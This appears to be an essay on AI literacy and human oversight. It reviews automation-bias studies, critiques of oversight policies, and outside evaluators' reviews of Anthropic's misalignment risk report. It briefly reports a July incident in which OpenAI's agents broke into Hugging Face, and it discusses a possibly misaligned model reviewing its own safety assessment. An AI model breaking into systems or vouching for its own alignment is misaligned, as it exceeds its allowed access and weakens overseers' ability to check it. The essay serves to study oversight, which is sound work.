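### What reviewers do with wrong advice

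Professional training and experience help reviewers less than one might hope. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases included predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others included predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

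In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI literacy training. They randomly assigned each doctor to see ChatGPT advice that was either error-free or wrong on three of six cases.

| Study | Reviewers | Correct with sound advice | Correct with wrong or biased advice |
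|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians (73% correct without AI) | 76% | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors with AI training | 85% | 73% (advice wrong on half the cases) |

The ordinary model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a hospital used a mixture of both kinds of predictions, they would do more harm than good once more than about a fifth were biased. Some clinicians also saw which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. These areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have exposed the bias. Seeing these areas reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a change that could be due to chance.

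Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. This experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

The result from Pakistan is the most uncomfortable for anyone who runs courses. The doctors had 20 hours of training, far more than most courses can offer, and were still misled by bad advice. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases it came with, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. The training could have helped, since the trial had no untrained group and doctors without the course might have done even worse.

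Bias against groups of people is even harder to catch. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender but were still affected by participants' own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

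A lack of fitting intentions may explain part of this result, but there is also a statistical reason. Suppose a system approves 70% of men and 60% of equally qualified women. An officer who sees ten of each has about a 40% chance of seeing at least as many women approved as men. Reading each file more carefully would not reveal the pattern. Someone who compares 1,000 men with 1,000 women will see about 700 approvals against 600, a gap far too large to be chance. The bank therefore needs someone who can see all the results, as well as officers who read individual files.

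### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. It finds that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes the algorithms seem safe. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, describes the same attitude in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

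The second fault also affects who takes the blame. When a system harms someone, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision, although its leaders chose the system and a vendor built it. This is unfair partly because, on Sterz and colleagues' account, an employee with four minutes per file and no way to see the errors lacks two of the conditions for responsibility.

Overseers seem to sense when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. An inquiry may still blame overseers who had no such choice if they are named on the paperwork.

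A nominal reviewer can also help an organisation avoid the law. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might hope to escape the restriction by having an employee click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

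Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

### Whether better conditions rescue oversight

Defenders of oversight can reply that these experiments mostly tested people in poor conditions. Participants worked alone on cases they would never see again, and no one reviewed their decisions. Perhaps training would work if overseers also had time, authority and institutional support.

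A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some evidence for this. Staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. For a period, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information the algorithm lacked, because they had heard the callers, and they had an established way to disagree. The fault wasn't a planned experiment, and the study doesn't show how much their training contributed.

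The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of dividing breast cancer screening between radiologists and AI, with almost 106,000 women taking part (Hernström et al., 2025). Half had the usual check by two radiologists. For the others, an AI scored each scan, and one radiologist read the low-scoring scans while two read the high-scoring ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together when a hospital plans the division of work carefully. It doesn't show that the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, since the gain could have come mostly from the AI helping them avoid their own.

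Sending overseers fewer cases also gives them more time for each one. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, guaranteed to include the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this is more accurate than letting people choose freely. But the person never sees the cases where the system's only answer is wrong, and can't correct a set that leaves out the right answer.

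Training alone has the weakest support. Sterz and colleagues, citing Green, report that its benefits are inconsistent, and the trial in Pakistan fits that. Training combined with authority, outside information and review has better support, but the evidence comes from a few settings, and no trial seems to separate the effects of each. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence, even if Green is too pessimistic about people.

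A bank could meet this demand by adding some known errors to its officers' ordinary files, with the officers' agreement. Suppose the system is right on 95 of 100 recommendations, and the officers catch three of the five wrong ones but overturn four of the right ones. Six decisions will then be wrong instead of five. Unless the errors they catch are worse than the ones they add, the bank should reorganise the review or drop it, and shouldn't tell customers that a human check protects them.

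### Trusting the people who check

A rejected applicant can't see the gap between 700 and 600 approvals in a single letter. Only a regulator, journalist or researcher with the bank's records can find it, and the applicant then has to decide whether to believe them. Most people are in the same position with nearly every AI system that affects them. The same applies to OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and to claims about whether the most capable models are safe.

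In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. One section argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. On October 20 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

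These two judgements are compatible, just as a doctor can think a patient is probably healthy and also think the patient's test was a bad one. But they justify different kinds of trust. A reader who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic will trust the company's safety methods more, although the review gives reasons to trust them less. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is weak evidence about the next model. Trust based on this review should therefore lapse when Anthropic releases a much more capable model.

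METR's reviewers provide some evidence about how far to trust METR itself. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during its checks.

Evaluators have since gained better access, but outsiders can't see much of what they found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. On November 5 the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what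 was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what it shows.

A committee of the British Parliament sought more information, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and added that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. By Goldman's test, that agreement adds little support for the conclusions, since METR's evidence came largely from Anthropic.

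In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned that if evaluators publish only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would know. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and tough. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its report on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra tells anyone who reads that report carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

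SE Gyges, a harsher critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges mainly objects that METR isn't independent, citing its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees, and it accepts valuable free access to the companies' models, though it refuses their cash. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can withdraw that access whenever it likes.

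SE Gyges ranks this last objection as the least serious, but it is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. The other objections have to be weighed against what METR has published. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic began revising the public version. In November, METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A captured evaluator would probably have avoided both findings. However, METR still agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and nobody has seen what would happen to its access if it disagreed.

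Ordinary readers don't need to know how to test a model to find out what the checker saw, who could block publication and whether the checker has ever reported bad news. They can also notice when five news stories all depend on one redacted document. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to give METR's conclusions a good deal of weight, but less to any that rest on evidence nobody else is allowed to see.

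### What literacy has to preserve

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* shows several ways in which oversight can fail, and each suggests something that AI literacy has to protect.

People need sources of information that don't depend on the AI system, as the ship's Loran-C didn't depend on its GPS. Without such a source, an overseer can only check whether the system's output is consistent with itself, and wrong output can be consistent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The review may have caught some errors, but if Claude were misaligned, its review would be among the least trustworthy parts of the report. The public loses its independent sources if companies control all the evidence, or if people rely only on chatbots to tell them whether chatbots are safe.

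Independent evidence helps only people who can interpret it. The chief officer had a radar echo but misread it. Doctors need to be able to read X-rays themselves, a skill they may lose if they stop practising it. Citizens need much less skill, but they need to be able to tell "the risk is low" from "the company has shown that the risk is low". People who can't tell the difference will take a review like METR's as an endorsement.

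Some people notice an error and keep quiet, as the second officer did about the buoy he hadn't seen. Professionals who put their company's interests ahead of fairness may do the same. The organisation's records then show that a person checked every decision and nobody objected, which makes a bad system look good. Trainers can have learners practise writing a short objection to a manager who wants to go ahead. They should include cases where the system is right, so that learners don't get into the habit of always objecting.

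The lookouts did speak up, but the officer on watch took no action. Overseers who object need a channel that leads to action, and individual literacy can't replace one. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania had such a channel through their supervisors. METR's review in May prompted a revision, but METR can't compel one, and the parliamentary committee was politely refused. When objections change nothing, people eventually stop making them, and the organisation loses its warnings just when it has come to rely on them. A course can at least teach overseers to ask, before accepting the job, who receives an override and what that person must do with it.

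All four of these could work perfectly and still serve a purpose that the people affected would reject. Article 14 mostly takes the purpose as given, since it aims to reduce the risks of a system used for its "intended purpose", which the provider defines. A loan officer can correct every mistake in a system that maximises profit and never get to ask whether the bank should also lend to people starting again after a bankruptcy. Accurate repayment forecasts don't settle that question of value. Cotra similarly argues that safety standards would probably balance safety and speed differently if outside scientists helped write them, because those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from moving fast.

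If people have no say in what an AI system is used for, they can only complain about how well it does a job that someone else chose. Schools can teach pupils to ask who chose the job before they ask how often the system is right. Voters can press for answers before the choice is final, which for a bank or a public agency usually means before it signs the contract.
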